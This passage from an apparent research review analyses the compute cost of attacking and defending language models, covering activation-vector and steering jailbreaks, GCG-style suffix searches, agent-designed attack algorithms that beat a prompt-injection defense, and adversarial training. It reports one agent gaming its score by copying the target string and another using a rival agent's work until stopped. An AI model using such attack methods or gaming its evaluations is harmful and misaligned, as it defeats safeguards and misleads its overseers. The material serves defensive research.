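The score is the share of target tokens that the model ranks first when it is given the correct target tokens before each one. This share falls as the target gets longer, and Fort records the length at which it reaches 50%. So when he reports that an attack controls 128 tokens, the model got about half the tokens right in a random string of that length. His examples of exact control are shorter. In a model with 1,024 numbers per vector, changing 25 of the numbers for one token made the model output "turtle" as the answer to a simple sum. Changing all 1,024 made it output 40 tokens of a poem.

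The number of controllable tokens grows in proportion to the number of attacked tokens:

controllable tokens = κ × attacked tokens

Fort calls κ the attack multiplier. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, attacking one token controlled 124 target tokens, two controlled 262, four controlled 511 and eight controlled 910. Fort also tested weaker attacks, in which the program could change only some of the numbers in a vector or had to make one perturbation work on several pairs of context and target. Limiting the attack to half the numbers, or attacking two pairs at once, roughly halved the number of target tokens it could control, as the law predicts.

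### Input bits and output bits

Fort explains the law by counting bits. If a vector has d numbers of p bits each, the attacker can set dp bits per attacked token. Choosing one output token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂ V bits. Suppose that the attacker must control χ bits of input to determine one bit of output, a quantity that Fort calls attack resistance. Then

κ = dp / (χ log₂ V).

For Pythia-1.4B, a vector has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. The vocabulary has 50,304 entries, so an output token takes 15.6 bits. If the resistance were 1, one vector would control about 2,100 tokens. The measured multiplier is 128.4 tokens per vector, or about 2,005 output bits, so the resistance is 32,768 / 2,005, or 16.3.

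If resistance is the same in every model, the multiplier should grow in proportion to the width of the activation vectors. The table gives Fort's results.

| Model | Width | Attack multiplier | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
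| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the number of parameters grows 40-fold, the width fivefold and the multiplier 4.3-fold. The multiplier therefore follows width much more closely than it follows parameter count.

The drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters is weak evidence that the larger model resists attacks better. With one attacked token, both models had a controllable length of 124. The 1.4B model was easier to control than the 2.8B model with eight attacked tokens, but harder when a single perturbation had to work on eight pairs at once. The 2.8B result still fits the theory poorly, since the theory predicts 25% more control from the wider vectors.

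Microsoft's Phi-1 is a larger exception. It has the same width as Pythia-1.4B and nearly as many parameters, but its multiplier is only a third as large. Its results also aren't linear, since attacking one, two and four tokens controlled 32, 77 and 205 tokens. Fort describes resistance as surprisingly constant, which is reasonable for the Pythia models, but it varies more than threefold across all eight models.

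### Replacing tokens on the smallest model

For comparison, Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens. The search went through the first few positions of a 40-token context in order, tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, and kept the best. Controlling one output token took about 12 replacements, controlling two took 17, and controlling four took 33. Fort's weighted average is about eight input tokens per output token. Perturbing one activation vector in the same model controlled 24 output tokens, about 200 times as many as replacing one token.

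Nearly all of this difference comes from the number of bits available. A token carries 15.6 bits, while an activation vector on this model carries 8,192. Per bit, replacing tokens was 2.6 times as effective as changing activations, with a resistance of 8.3 for tokens and 21.7 for activations. Fort thinks this makes sense because the model was trained on tokens and not on arbitrary vectors.

The same reasoning gives a different forecast for text attacks on larger models. A replaced token and an output token each carry log₂ V bits, so the vocabulary size cancels and the multiplier is 1/χ, with no width term. A wider model should therefore be no easier to control through its text unless its resistance χ also changes. Fort replaced tokens only on the smallest Pythia model, so his study does not test this forecast. His search also visited each position only once, and a better algorithm might need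 fewer than eight tokens.

### The same number of steps at every size

Three hundred steps of activation search gave at least as much control over the larger Pythia models as over the smallest, so the number of steps does not have to grow with model size to reach the same result. At a target length of 24 tokens, for example, the search got about half the tokens right on Pythia-70M and more than half on every larger model. As with GCG, a fixed number of steps uses the same share of pretraining compute for every Pythia model, and would use a smaller share for larger models if training data grew with model size.

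Fort did not measure the minimum number of steps needed, so larger models might need fewer than 300. Or the 2.8B model might have needed more than 300 steps to reach the control its width predicts.

### Longer searches and larger models

The law and the table of models come from the first version of the study, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023). The 2025 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds the worked examples and a plot of the input and output bits in every successful attack, and presents the results as an upper bound on vulnerability. They are an upper bound in the sense that every token has its own vector, so a perturbation can imitate any replacement. But the measured multipliers are not a limit on what activation attacks could achieve, since a better search might control more tokens.

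Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar experiment in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, with up to 5,000 steps and models of up to 8 billion parameters. To find out how much text a vector can store, they placed one adjustable vector before a text and optimized it until the model could reproduce the text. The table gives their results for strings of random words, counting only the tokens that the model could not predict without the vector. The last column is the width divided by that count.

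| Model | Width | Tokens gained from one vector | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 61 | 12.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 77 | 13.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 144 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 135 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 295 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 623 | 6.6 |

The dip at 2.8 billion parameters persists with up to 17 times as many steps, so Fort's short search probably didn't cause it. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia models had too little training for their size. The two Llama models fit Fort's theory well, since doubling the width gives about twice the control.

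However, width is a poor predictor of the gain across model families. Among models with vectors of 2,048 numbers, the gain ranged from 129 tokens for Meta's older OPT-1.3B to 315 for Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B. Kuratov and colleagues attribute the larger gains to better pretraining, including more data and compute. If they are right, training a model for longer also makes its activations easier to control.

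Their results also support counting in bits. A single vector could make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book but only 792 tokens of random words. In both cases, the vector removed between 4,500 and 4,900 bits of the model's uncertainty about the text. The limit depends on how improbable the text is to the model, and random strings are about as improbable as text gets. A harmful reply in ordinary English should therefore take far fewer bits per token than Fort's random targets.

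Both studies gave the model the correct earlier tokens when scoring each new one. A model that writes freely has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026), vectors that got 99.1% of tokens right under the easier scoring reproduced only 0.4% when the model wrote freely. Almost all the errors under the easier scoring were in the first two tokens, and in free writing everything after them went wrong.

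They then lengthened the target one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at every stage. One vector still controlled an average of 1,438 tokens of book text on Llama-3.1-8B and 430 on Pythia-1.4B. The Pythia figure is well above the 160 tokens that Kuratov and colleagues reached with a 99% threshold. On SmolLM2-1.7B, changing how the program represents the vector raised the length from 335 tokens to 957. A multiplier therefore depends partly on the search method, as a GCG success rate does.

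Tarasov and colleagues also found that depth matters, although Fort's formula has no term for it. They cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained it. A vector controlled 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider vectors, so comparisons between whole models can't separate the two effects.

### Chat models with safety training

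Fort, Kuratov and Tarasov did not compare models before and after safety training, so no one has shown that the law holds for a model taught to refuse. The law suggests that refusal training would be a small obstacle. If refusal training cut the probability of a compliant opening to one in a million, the attacker would have to supply about 20 bits. At Pythia-1.4B's resistance, that takes 330 input bits, or about 20 of the 2,048 numbers in one vector.

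The evidence from chat models consists of success rates. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient search over embeddings succeeded on 58% to 100% of harmful requests for six chat models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Success rates showed no clear trend with model size.

Other studies use activation steering, which adds the same direction to a model's activations at every position. The direction is usually the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, so there is no search for each request. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) steered six ordinary chat models of 0.27 to 8 billion parameters away from refusing, and succeeded at least 98% of the time on each. They judged success only by matching phrases in the reply,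 but there was no sign in the results that size protects a model.

Experiments that measure the strength of steering disagree about size:

- In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), the effect shrank as models grew. The fitted curve falls from 0.21 at 7 billion parameters to 0.09 at 13 billion. But the curve has three adjustable numbers and the study has three models, so a close fit means little.
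- In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the effect grew about 3.4-fold from Pythia-160M to Pythia-6.9B, with no further growth after 2.8 billion parameters.
- In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an apparent trend across Qwen3 sizes disappeared once the researchers measured the interventions in comparable units. The same nominal strength had displaced between 12% and 27% of the activations' length, depending on the model.

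The Qwen3 result may explain some of the disagreement, because the same strength is a larger perturbation in one model than in another. Fort's results don't have this problem, since his search could make the perturbation as large as necessary. For the same reason, they don't show whether attacks on larger models succeed with smaller perturbations.

### Internal states that no text produces

A perturbed vector usually corresponds to no possible input. Just after the embedding layer of Pythia-1.4B, a token can have one of only 50,304 vectors, while a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can take 2^32,768 values. Gradient descent is not restricted to the token vectors, so it is extremely unlikely to stop on one.

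Mishra and colleagues prove a similar result for steering at deeper layers, where each vector depends on all the text so far. A steered activation can match the activations from a given prompt only if the model's weights satisfy an exact equation. Activations are real-analytic functions of the weights (a strict form of smoothness), so the equation holds either for all weights or for a set with zero volume. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the equation fails. Because the possible prompts can be listed one by one, the zero-volume sets for all prompts combined still have zero volume. A model with randomly initialized weights therefore has zero probability of a match with any prompt, and ordinary training preserves this.

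The proof covers only exact matches. A prompt with nearly the same activations would probably produce nearly the same reply, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come. They tested three chat models of 0.5 to about 1 billion parameters, using ten prompts for each kind of steering. Their program tried every token at each position to find the text behind a given set of activations. It recovered the original prompt from normal activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model refused it as before.

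A prompt can cause the same behavior as steering without producing the same activations. When Mishra and colleagues put 32 or 64 examples of harmful answers before a request, the model often complied, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. An activation attack therefore doesn't show that a text attack exists, and a model may still be unsafe when no prompt reproduces the steered activations.

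Some products let an attacker supply more than text. Fort points out that certain retrieval systems insert documents as vectors, and that many models turn images into vectors and place them among the text tokens. The attack can work even when the attacked vector is far from the reply. On Pythia-70M, putting 100 tokens of unrelated text between them made no difference, and with 2,000 tokens between them, one vector still controlled about eight tokens of the reply.

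When an unrestricted activation attack succeeds, a developer learns little about what input text could make the model do. If one vector can make a model reproduce hundreds of random words, some vector can probably make it produce any short harmful reply. Mishra and colleagues' results show how misleading such a test can be. They tested the ordinary Llama-3-8B chat model and a version with extra adversarial training against changes to its activations. A simple text attack that forces the first word of the reply succeeded 93% of the time on the ordinary model and never on the other. Steering the activations succeeded 99% of the time on the ordinary model and 91% on the other.

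## AI agents that design cheaper search algorithms

Most of the text searches described so far used GCG, which dates from 2023. A better algorithm can find a working input with less compute, which lowers the search-to-training ratio even if the model and its training stay the same. Researchers improved on GCG by hand in 2024, and AI coding agents improved on it further in 2026, although the gain varied greatly between models.

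### Two improvements from 2024

GCG spends nearly all of its compute testing candidates. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids most of these tests by relaxing the tokens, which means replacing each token in the suffix with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. The method can then follow the gradient directly. After each adjustment, it corrects the weights so that they add up to 1 again and favor a few tokens. It then takes the token with the largest weight at each position and tests the resulting text on the model.

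One such step takes about as much compute as 4 forward passes, compared with 259 for a GCG step with 256 candidates. But it makes less progress, so the method needs many more steps. On three 7-billion-parameter models, the method matched GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the time. Its advantage was smaller on Vicuna-7B with a limit of 60 seconds per request, where it succeeded on 87% of requests and GCG on 83%. The comparison may overstate the method's advantage, because Geisler and colleagues tuned it on Vicuna over 128 configurations and, for lack of memory, ran GCG with half its usual batch size or less.

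In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024), Zhao, Zheng and colleagues kept GCG's candidates but tested most of them on a much smaller "draft" model. In their main experiment, the target was Llama-2-7B-Chat and the draft model was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

1. The target computes the gradient, and the program draws 512 candidates as usual.
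2. The draft model scores all 512, and the target scores a random 32 of them.
3. The program compares how the two models rank those 32. The better they agree, the fewer further candidates it sends to the target.
4. The target scores the candidates that the draft model liked best, about 35 on average, and the program keeps the best one that the target has scored.

The target therefore scores about 67 candidates instead of 512. Zhao and colleagues found that compute per step fell from 202 to 41 TFLOPs, while the success rate over 500 steps rose from 69% to 81%. They suspect that the rougher selection helps by adding randomness to a search that otherwise always takes the best swap it finds.

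Probe sampling weakens the link between the compute for a step and the size of the target, because the draft model's work stays the same however large the target is. If the target has N parameters, the draft model has n, and the target scores c candidates, a step on a text of L tokens takes about

(c + 3) × 2NL + 512 × 2nL.

Only the first term grows with the size of the target. With GPT-2 as the draft model, the second term is small, so a step on a target ten times larger still takes about nine times as much compute. A draft model with 1.3 billion parameters would reduce that factor to about five, but each step on a 7-billion-parameter target would take more compute than with GPT-2.

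These figures assume that the draft model is as good a guide to a large target as to a small one. Zhao and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter targets, and the choice of draft model mattered even at that size. Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of Llama 2, did best, with 91% success on a separate set of requests. Google's Flan-T5 reached only 57%, below plain GCG's 66%, although its rankings agreed with the target's more closely than any other draft model's did. A developer who already has smaller versions of a model may therefore have a better draft model than an outsider. Using the draft model for the whole search would make the compute required independent of target size, but suffixes found entirely on a surrogate model often fail on the target.

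### Agents that rewrite the algorithm

In *Claudini*, researchers gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published search methods and a program for scoring new ones. In each round, an agent studied the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it and noted what to try next. Each attack was limited to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so an algorithm could not score better just by running longer.

The agents had to make Qwen2.5-7B produce strings of random tokens. This excludes tricks that work only for jailbreaks, such as pushing the model to begin its reply with "Sure". The score was the average loss over the string's tokens. A loss of 0 means the model is certain to produce the string, and a loss of 2.3 means each token typically has a probability of about 10%.

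For comparison, the researchers tuned the settings of 25 published methods with Optuna, a standard tuning program, running 100 trials on each. On new random strings, the best tuned method had a loss of 2.45. The best algorithm designed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a loss of 0.26, and the best by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 0.24, both about a tenth as high. A loss of 2.45 means the typical token has a probability of about 9%, and a loss of 0.26 means about 77%.

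Other agents did less well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 2.10, slightly better than the tuned method, and GLM-5.1 reached 3.64, which is worse.

The tenfold gain applies only to Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers also ran the methods on four other models, again with 10¹⁷ FLOPs per attack. The table gives the average loss for several methods. I-GCG, a later variant of GCG, had the lowest average of the tuned methods. The last row is the Opus algorithm that reached a loss of 0.26.

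| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| Projected gradient descent | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| Probe sampling | 6.68 | 4.12 | 4.82 | 1.92 | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
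| Opus 4.6 algorithm | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

On average, the Opus algorithm's loss was about a quarter lower than the best tuned method's. It did very well on Llama-3-8B, which the agents had not used during development. On Llama-2-7B it did worse than plain GCG, and on Gemma-2-2B an untuned published method reached a loss of 0.27, lower than any of the Opus algorithms tested did.

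The two improvements from 2024 also look smaller here. With equal compute, projected gradient descent was no better than GCG on average, and probe sampling was only slightly better. On Llama-2-7B, where Zhao and colleagues measured a fivefold speedup per step, probe sampling lowered the loss only from 4.15 to 4.12. Forcing random tokens is a different task from jailbreaking, and the researchers warn that a method that scores poorly here may still work well for jailbreaking. But the results show that a speedup measured on one task may not carry over to another.

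Much of the progress came from ordinary tuning, which lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, about as low as the best untuned method in the comparison. Only seven of the 33 untuned entries beat plain GCG. Experiments that run GCG with its original settings, as many size comparisons do, therefore overestimate the compute that a careful attacker needs.

### The same defense at 8 and 70 billion parameters

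The researchers next tried the agents' algorithms on prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that Shi and colleagues studied in Gemini. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to ignore instructions in a part of the prompt reserved for untrusted text.

In the *Claudini* test, each untrusted text contained a planted instruction followed by a 20-token suffix that the search optimized. An attack succeeded if the model answered "Hacked" instead of doing what the user asked. The researchers attacked 50 prompts on each model, allowing 10¹⁷ FLOPs per attack on the 8-billion-parameter model and 10¹⁸ on the 70-billion-parameter model. The table compares their results with Chen and colleagues' GCG test, which used 208 prompts and the same target word.

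| Attack | Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 500 steps | before the defense | 87.0% | 98.1% |
| GCG, up to 500 steps | Meta-SecAlign | 20.7% | 47.1% |
| Opus 4.6 algorithm | Meta-SecAlign | 84% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 algorithm | Meta-SecAlign | 92% | 100% |

The best tuned earlier method succeeded on 82% of the prompts at 70 billion parameters, and it also ranked below the agents' algorithms at 8 billion. The agents' algorithms did far better than Chen and colleagues' GCG search. They probably also used less compute, because the FLOP limits allow only about a quarter of what 500 steps of GCG need.

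In every row, the larger model was easier to break. Part of the difference could be chance, since the Kimi algorithm failed on only four of 50 prompts at the smaller size. Besides being larger, the 70-billion-parameter model is a later release (Llama 3.3 rather than Llama 3.1), and the researchers ran it at 4-bit precision and the smaller model at 16-bit.

Prompt injection may also work better on larger models, for a reason that doesn't apply to jailbreaking. The planted instruction is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it, and a model that is better at following instructions may be more likely to obey. Chen and colleagues found some support for this in three undefended Llama models. The model that was best at following instructions was the most vulnerable on every benchmark they compared, but it was the same size as the second best, so size alone can't explain the result.

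### The share of training compute

Both base models had about the same amount of pretraining data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives about 15 trillion tokens for the Llama 3 family, and the Llama 3.3 model card hosted by NVIDIA gives the same figure. The search-to-training ratios are therefore

- 8B: 10¹⁷ / (6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion) = 1.4×10⁻⁷
- 70B: 10¹⁸ / (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion) = 1.6×10⁻⁷.

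Each attack could use up to about one 7-millionth of the model's pretraining compute. This share is nearly the same at both sizes because the researchers raised the limit roughly in proportion to model size. With these limits, which allow about the same number of search steps for each model, the attacks broke the larger model at least as often as the smaller one.

The limits are also upper bounds on the compute a search needs. A search that succeeds every time within 10¹⁸ FLOPs might have succeeded with much less, and it would take tests at smaller limits to find out how much.

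For the same reason, the results don't directly show how much compute the new algorithms save. Howe and colleagues' log-odds curve allows a rough estimate, although they fitted it to classifiers. At a slope of 1, the best tuned method, which succeeded 82% of the time, would need about 3 times as much compute to reach 93% and 11 times as much to reach 98%. Fifty successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 93%, so the agents' algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3 or considerably more. At a slope of 0.5, the factors for 93% and 98% would be about 9 and 120.

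### The one-off cost of the agents' work

An attacker has to develop an algorithm only once. Each agent could run up to 100 experiments, and each experiment attacked five random strings with 10¹⁷ FLOPs per string. The total for 100 experiments is 5×10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is as much as 50 attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model at the full compute limit, or about 8 millionths of that model's pretraining compute.

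Running the agents themselves adds to this compute. The GPT-5.5 run processed 260 million tokens. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but if it uses 100 billion parameters per token, processing those tokens took about another 5×10¹⁹ FLOPs. Much of the text was probably earlier context that the agent reread, which takes less compute when results from the first reading are stored. A reasonable estimate of the total is about 10²⁰ FLOPs, but it could be several times too high or too low.

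The agents needed little compute or money. GPT-5.5's experiments took about 19 minutes each, so 100 of them would take 32 hours, or about 160 GPU-hours on the five GPUs each agent had. By comparison, training Llama 3.3 70B took 7.0 million GPU-hours, and Chen and colleagues needed 56 GPU-hours, on newer GPUs, to train the defense into the larger model. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions that cost $20 to $200.

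Tuning the published methods took more compute than running an agent. Optuna ran 100 trials for each of 25 methods, 25 times as many experiments as one agent ran, and its best result was still weaker than the algorithms from Opus and Kimi.

The resources needed to design an algorithm also didn't depend on the size of the final target. The agents improved their algorithms on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the same algorithms then worked on a model ten times larger, from another company and with a defense the agents had never seen. Only the search for each new suffix had to run on the large model. If this holds for much larger models, designing an algorithm will take negligible resources compared with using it.

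### Recombined ideas, one target word and one defense

The agents mostly combined published ideas and adjusted their settings, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. In two separate runs, Opus and Kimi combined the same two existing methods, with different settings. This makes the gain look easy to reproduce, but it also suggests that agents could run out of useful methods to combine. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do, partly because their setup made an agent run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher would also test smaller pieces.

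The agents also needed supervision. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 lowered the loss by copying the target string into the starting input, which improved the score without improving the search. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison. In another run, an agent found a competing agent's work on the same machines and tried to build on it, so the researchers stopped the run and rolled it back to an earlier point. The estimate of 10²⁰ FLOPs does not include this human effort.

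The prompt injection test is easy in some respects. The target was the same single word in all 50 attacks, and the planted text already contained a request for it. A jailbreak has to produce a long harmful answer, and a developer looking for unknown failures may not know what output to search for. The search also worked directly on tokens. Some of the suffixes may turn into different tokens when converted to text and back, so an attacker who can only submit text might not be able to use all of them.

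Meta-SecAlign is also the only defense in the size comparison. Chen and colleagues trained it on simple planted instructions rather than inputs found by search, and their tests had already shown that GCG could often get past it. The results therefore don't show how well the agents' algorithms would work against a model trained on the suffixes they find. Developers could run that test, because they have the weights that the new algorithms need, and the algorithms let developers, like attackers, search with less compute.

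## The cost of adversarial training on searched inputs

Adversarial training needs many searched inputs because the model has to learn from attacks on many different requests, and each update to its weights can make old attacks useless. The original version of GCG was too slow for this. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 GPU to find one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model. Their 2024 training method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), avoids this problem by continuing to improve old suffixes instead of starting each search from scratch.

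### Reusing suffixes between updates

R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with its own suffix. One training step goes as follows.

1. The program draws 8 cases at random from the pool and runs 5 steps of GCG on each suffix against the current model.
2. It adds up three losses. The first penalizes the model for giving probability to the harmful opening, the second rewards a fixed refusal, and the third trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.
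3. It updates the model's weights to lower the total.

Every 50 training steps, the program also resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. Reusing suffixes works because one update changes the model only slightly, so a suffix that nearly worked before is still a good starting point. Over 500 training steps, the program makes 4,000 suffix updates, which take 20,000 GCG steps in total. Counting the resets, the program works on roughly 500 suffixes, so each gets about 40 steps on average, compared with 500 in a fresh search.

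The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 A100-hours. If each of the 4,000 updates had used a fresh search, the searches alone would have taken about 1,300 A100-hours. The reported settings don't fully explain the 128 A100-hours, because 20,000 GCG steps at the speed of a fresh search would take only 13 A100-hours. Either the weight updates and overhead took up most of the run, or the program searched more suffixes than the description suggests, for example 8 on each GPU.

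GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the resulting R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, but those two models had different pretraining. Zephyr 7B is a closer comparison because it comes from the same base model as R2D2, Mistral 7B, but had no adversarial training. In a later test on 40 requests, *MixAT* (2025) found that GCG succeeded 85% of the time against Zephyr and never against the R2D2 model.

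Protection was weaker against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR, where a second model rewrites the request. In the *MixAT* test, at least one of several attacks worked on 77.5% of requests. The R2D2 model also answered only 30% of a set of harmless requests, so some of its robustness came from refusing too much. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that R2D2 refused to tell a story when the request was a plain command but agreed when the same request was polite.

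### The training run in FLOPs

An A100 can perform up to 312 TFLOPs per second at 16-bit precision, but real programs reach only part of that. At an assumed utilization of 40%, the R2D2 run used

128 × 3,600 × 312×10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 5.8×10¹⁹ FLOPs.

Mistral has not published how many tokens it trained its 7-billion-parameter model on, so Meta's first Llama 7B stands in for it here. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate Llama's training compute at 4×10²² FLOPs by applying the 6ND rule to its 6.7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The whole R2D2 run would be about 0.14% of that, and even 4,000 fresh searches would have used 1.5%.

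Compute was therefore an obstacle for academic researchers, who usually start from a finished model and have far fewer GPUs, but not a serious one for a company that could pretrain such a model.

### From a few hundred inputs to millions

A few hundred suffixes cover only a small part of what can go wrong with a chat model. Suppose a developer trains against 1,000 harmful behaviors in 100 contexts each, and repeats the searches in each of 10 rounds as the model changes. That takes a million searched inputs. A 500-step search on a model trained on 18 trillion tokens uses about 5×10⁻⁷ of its pretraining compute, so a million searches use about half as much compute as pretraining.

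The table shows search compute as a share of pretraining compute, calculated from the formula for GCG's compute with 100-token texts and 512 candidates per step.

| Inputs searched | 500 steps each, 1 trillion training tokens | 500 steps each, 18 trillion training tokens | 5 steps each, 18 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 5% | 0.05% |
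| 1 million | 9 times pretraining | 48% | 0.5% |
| 100 million | 860 times pretraining | 48 times pretraining | 48% |

The last column applies only when the developer already has suffixes that nearly work, as in R2D2. The formula may also overestimate the compute somewhat. At 40% utilization, the 20 minutes that Mazeika and colleagues measured come to 1.5×10¹⁷ FLOPs, less than half the formula's estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model. Their program probably stored and reused the model's computation on the request.

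Model size cancels out of these shares, as it does for a single search, but if the training data grows in proportion to the model, a tenfold increase in size cuts the share to a tenth. Searching a million inputs instead of 1,000 raises the share a thousandfold, far more than the 28-fold increase in search rounds that Xiu and colleagues measured between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Whether the share is negligible or large therefore depends mostly on how many inputs the developer has to search.

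Nobody knows how many inputs adversarial training requires for a large chat model. Among the spam classifiers that Canale analyzed, larger models needed fewer inputs. If chat models followed the same pattern, larger ones would require fewer searches.

Canale also proves that if the total cost is a sum of power laws with different exponents, the curve gets steeper as models grow, because the fastest-growing term comes to dominate. This makes such forecasts risky. Suppose that fixing one weakness costs 100 units on a small model and grows as N^0.5, while fixing another costs 1 unit and grows as N^1.2. The second weakness hardly matters on the small model, but on a model a thousand times larger, the first costs about 3,200 units and the second 4,000. A fit to small models would miss the growth of the second cost. The spam data do curve slightly upward, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.06). A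 chat model can fail in many more ways than a spam filter, so the risk is greater for chat models.

### Perturbing vectors instead of searching for tokens

Most newer methods avoid the token search during training. Xhonneux and colleagues perturb the embedding vectors of a harmful request, using 10 gradient steps to make a harmful reply more likely, then train the model to refuse despite the perturbation. They limit the change in each vector to 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Fort's experiments suggest that an attack without a limit could force nearly any output. The model would then have little chance of learning to resist it.

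Each attack in the new method takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes. The five GCG steps in an R2D2 update take 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, about 128 times as many in total. Timings on one A100 are consistent with this ratio. An R2D2 training step took 1,568 seconds for 256 examples, or 6.1 seconds per example. A step with the new method took 3.2 seconds for 64 examples, or 0.05 seconds per example.

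Xhonneux and colleagues report that their method takes at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2 over a whole training run. This ratio is probably too high, because they count 2,000 training steps for R2D2, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500. With 500 steps and 8 suffixes per step, R2D2's searches would take about 10 million passes instead of 166 million. The two versions of Xhonneux and colleagues' method take 234,000 and 553,000 passes, so the reductions would be 44-fold and 19-fold.

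Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations inside the model as well. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested an early form on models of up to 7 billion parameters. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) chose perturbations to elicit specific harmful replies and applied them at four layers spread through the model. By their count, this took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but the measured GPU-hours fell only about 36-fold.

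*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* reports even smaller savings for classifiers. The table gives its results for film reviews, with compute in TFLOPs per 512-token training example. Before training, GCG succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three models.

| Model | R2D2: compute | R2D2: GCG success | Latent training: compute | Latent training: GCG success | Pruned method: compute | Pruned method: GCG success |
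|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 162 | 19% | 29 | 14% | 20 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 331 | 35% | 66 | 10% | 39 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,750 | 58% | 167 | 2% | 140 | 15% |

Latent training took 5 to 22 times less compute than R2D2 and left the models more robust to GCG. Latent training's compute rose in proportion to model size and was about seven times that of pretraining on the same number of tokens. R2D2's compute rose elevenfold between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The compute for each search is proportional to model size under the researchers' formula, so the rest of that increase must come from more searching per training example.

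The pruned method runs its attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of the feed-forward neurons removed, and trains only a tiny set of added parameters. It saved another 30% of compute on average, but the models were less robust than with full latent training. Removing half of the feed-forward neurons on Pythia-1.4B raised GCG's success rate to 89%. The copy therefore has to stay nearly as large as the model, which limits how much compute the method can save.

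By the same counting rules, a 10-step embedding attack plus the weight update takes 48NL FLOPs, compared with 515,000NL for a 500-step GCG search. For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, using the embedding attack on a million inputs of 100 tokens would take about 0.004% of pretraining compute, and 100 million inputs would take 0.4%. Compute would then hardly limit the number of inputs, provided that training on embedding attacks also teaches the model to resist attacks made of real text.

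### Protection against real text

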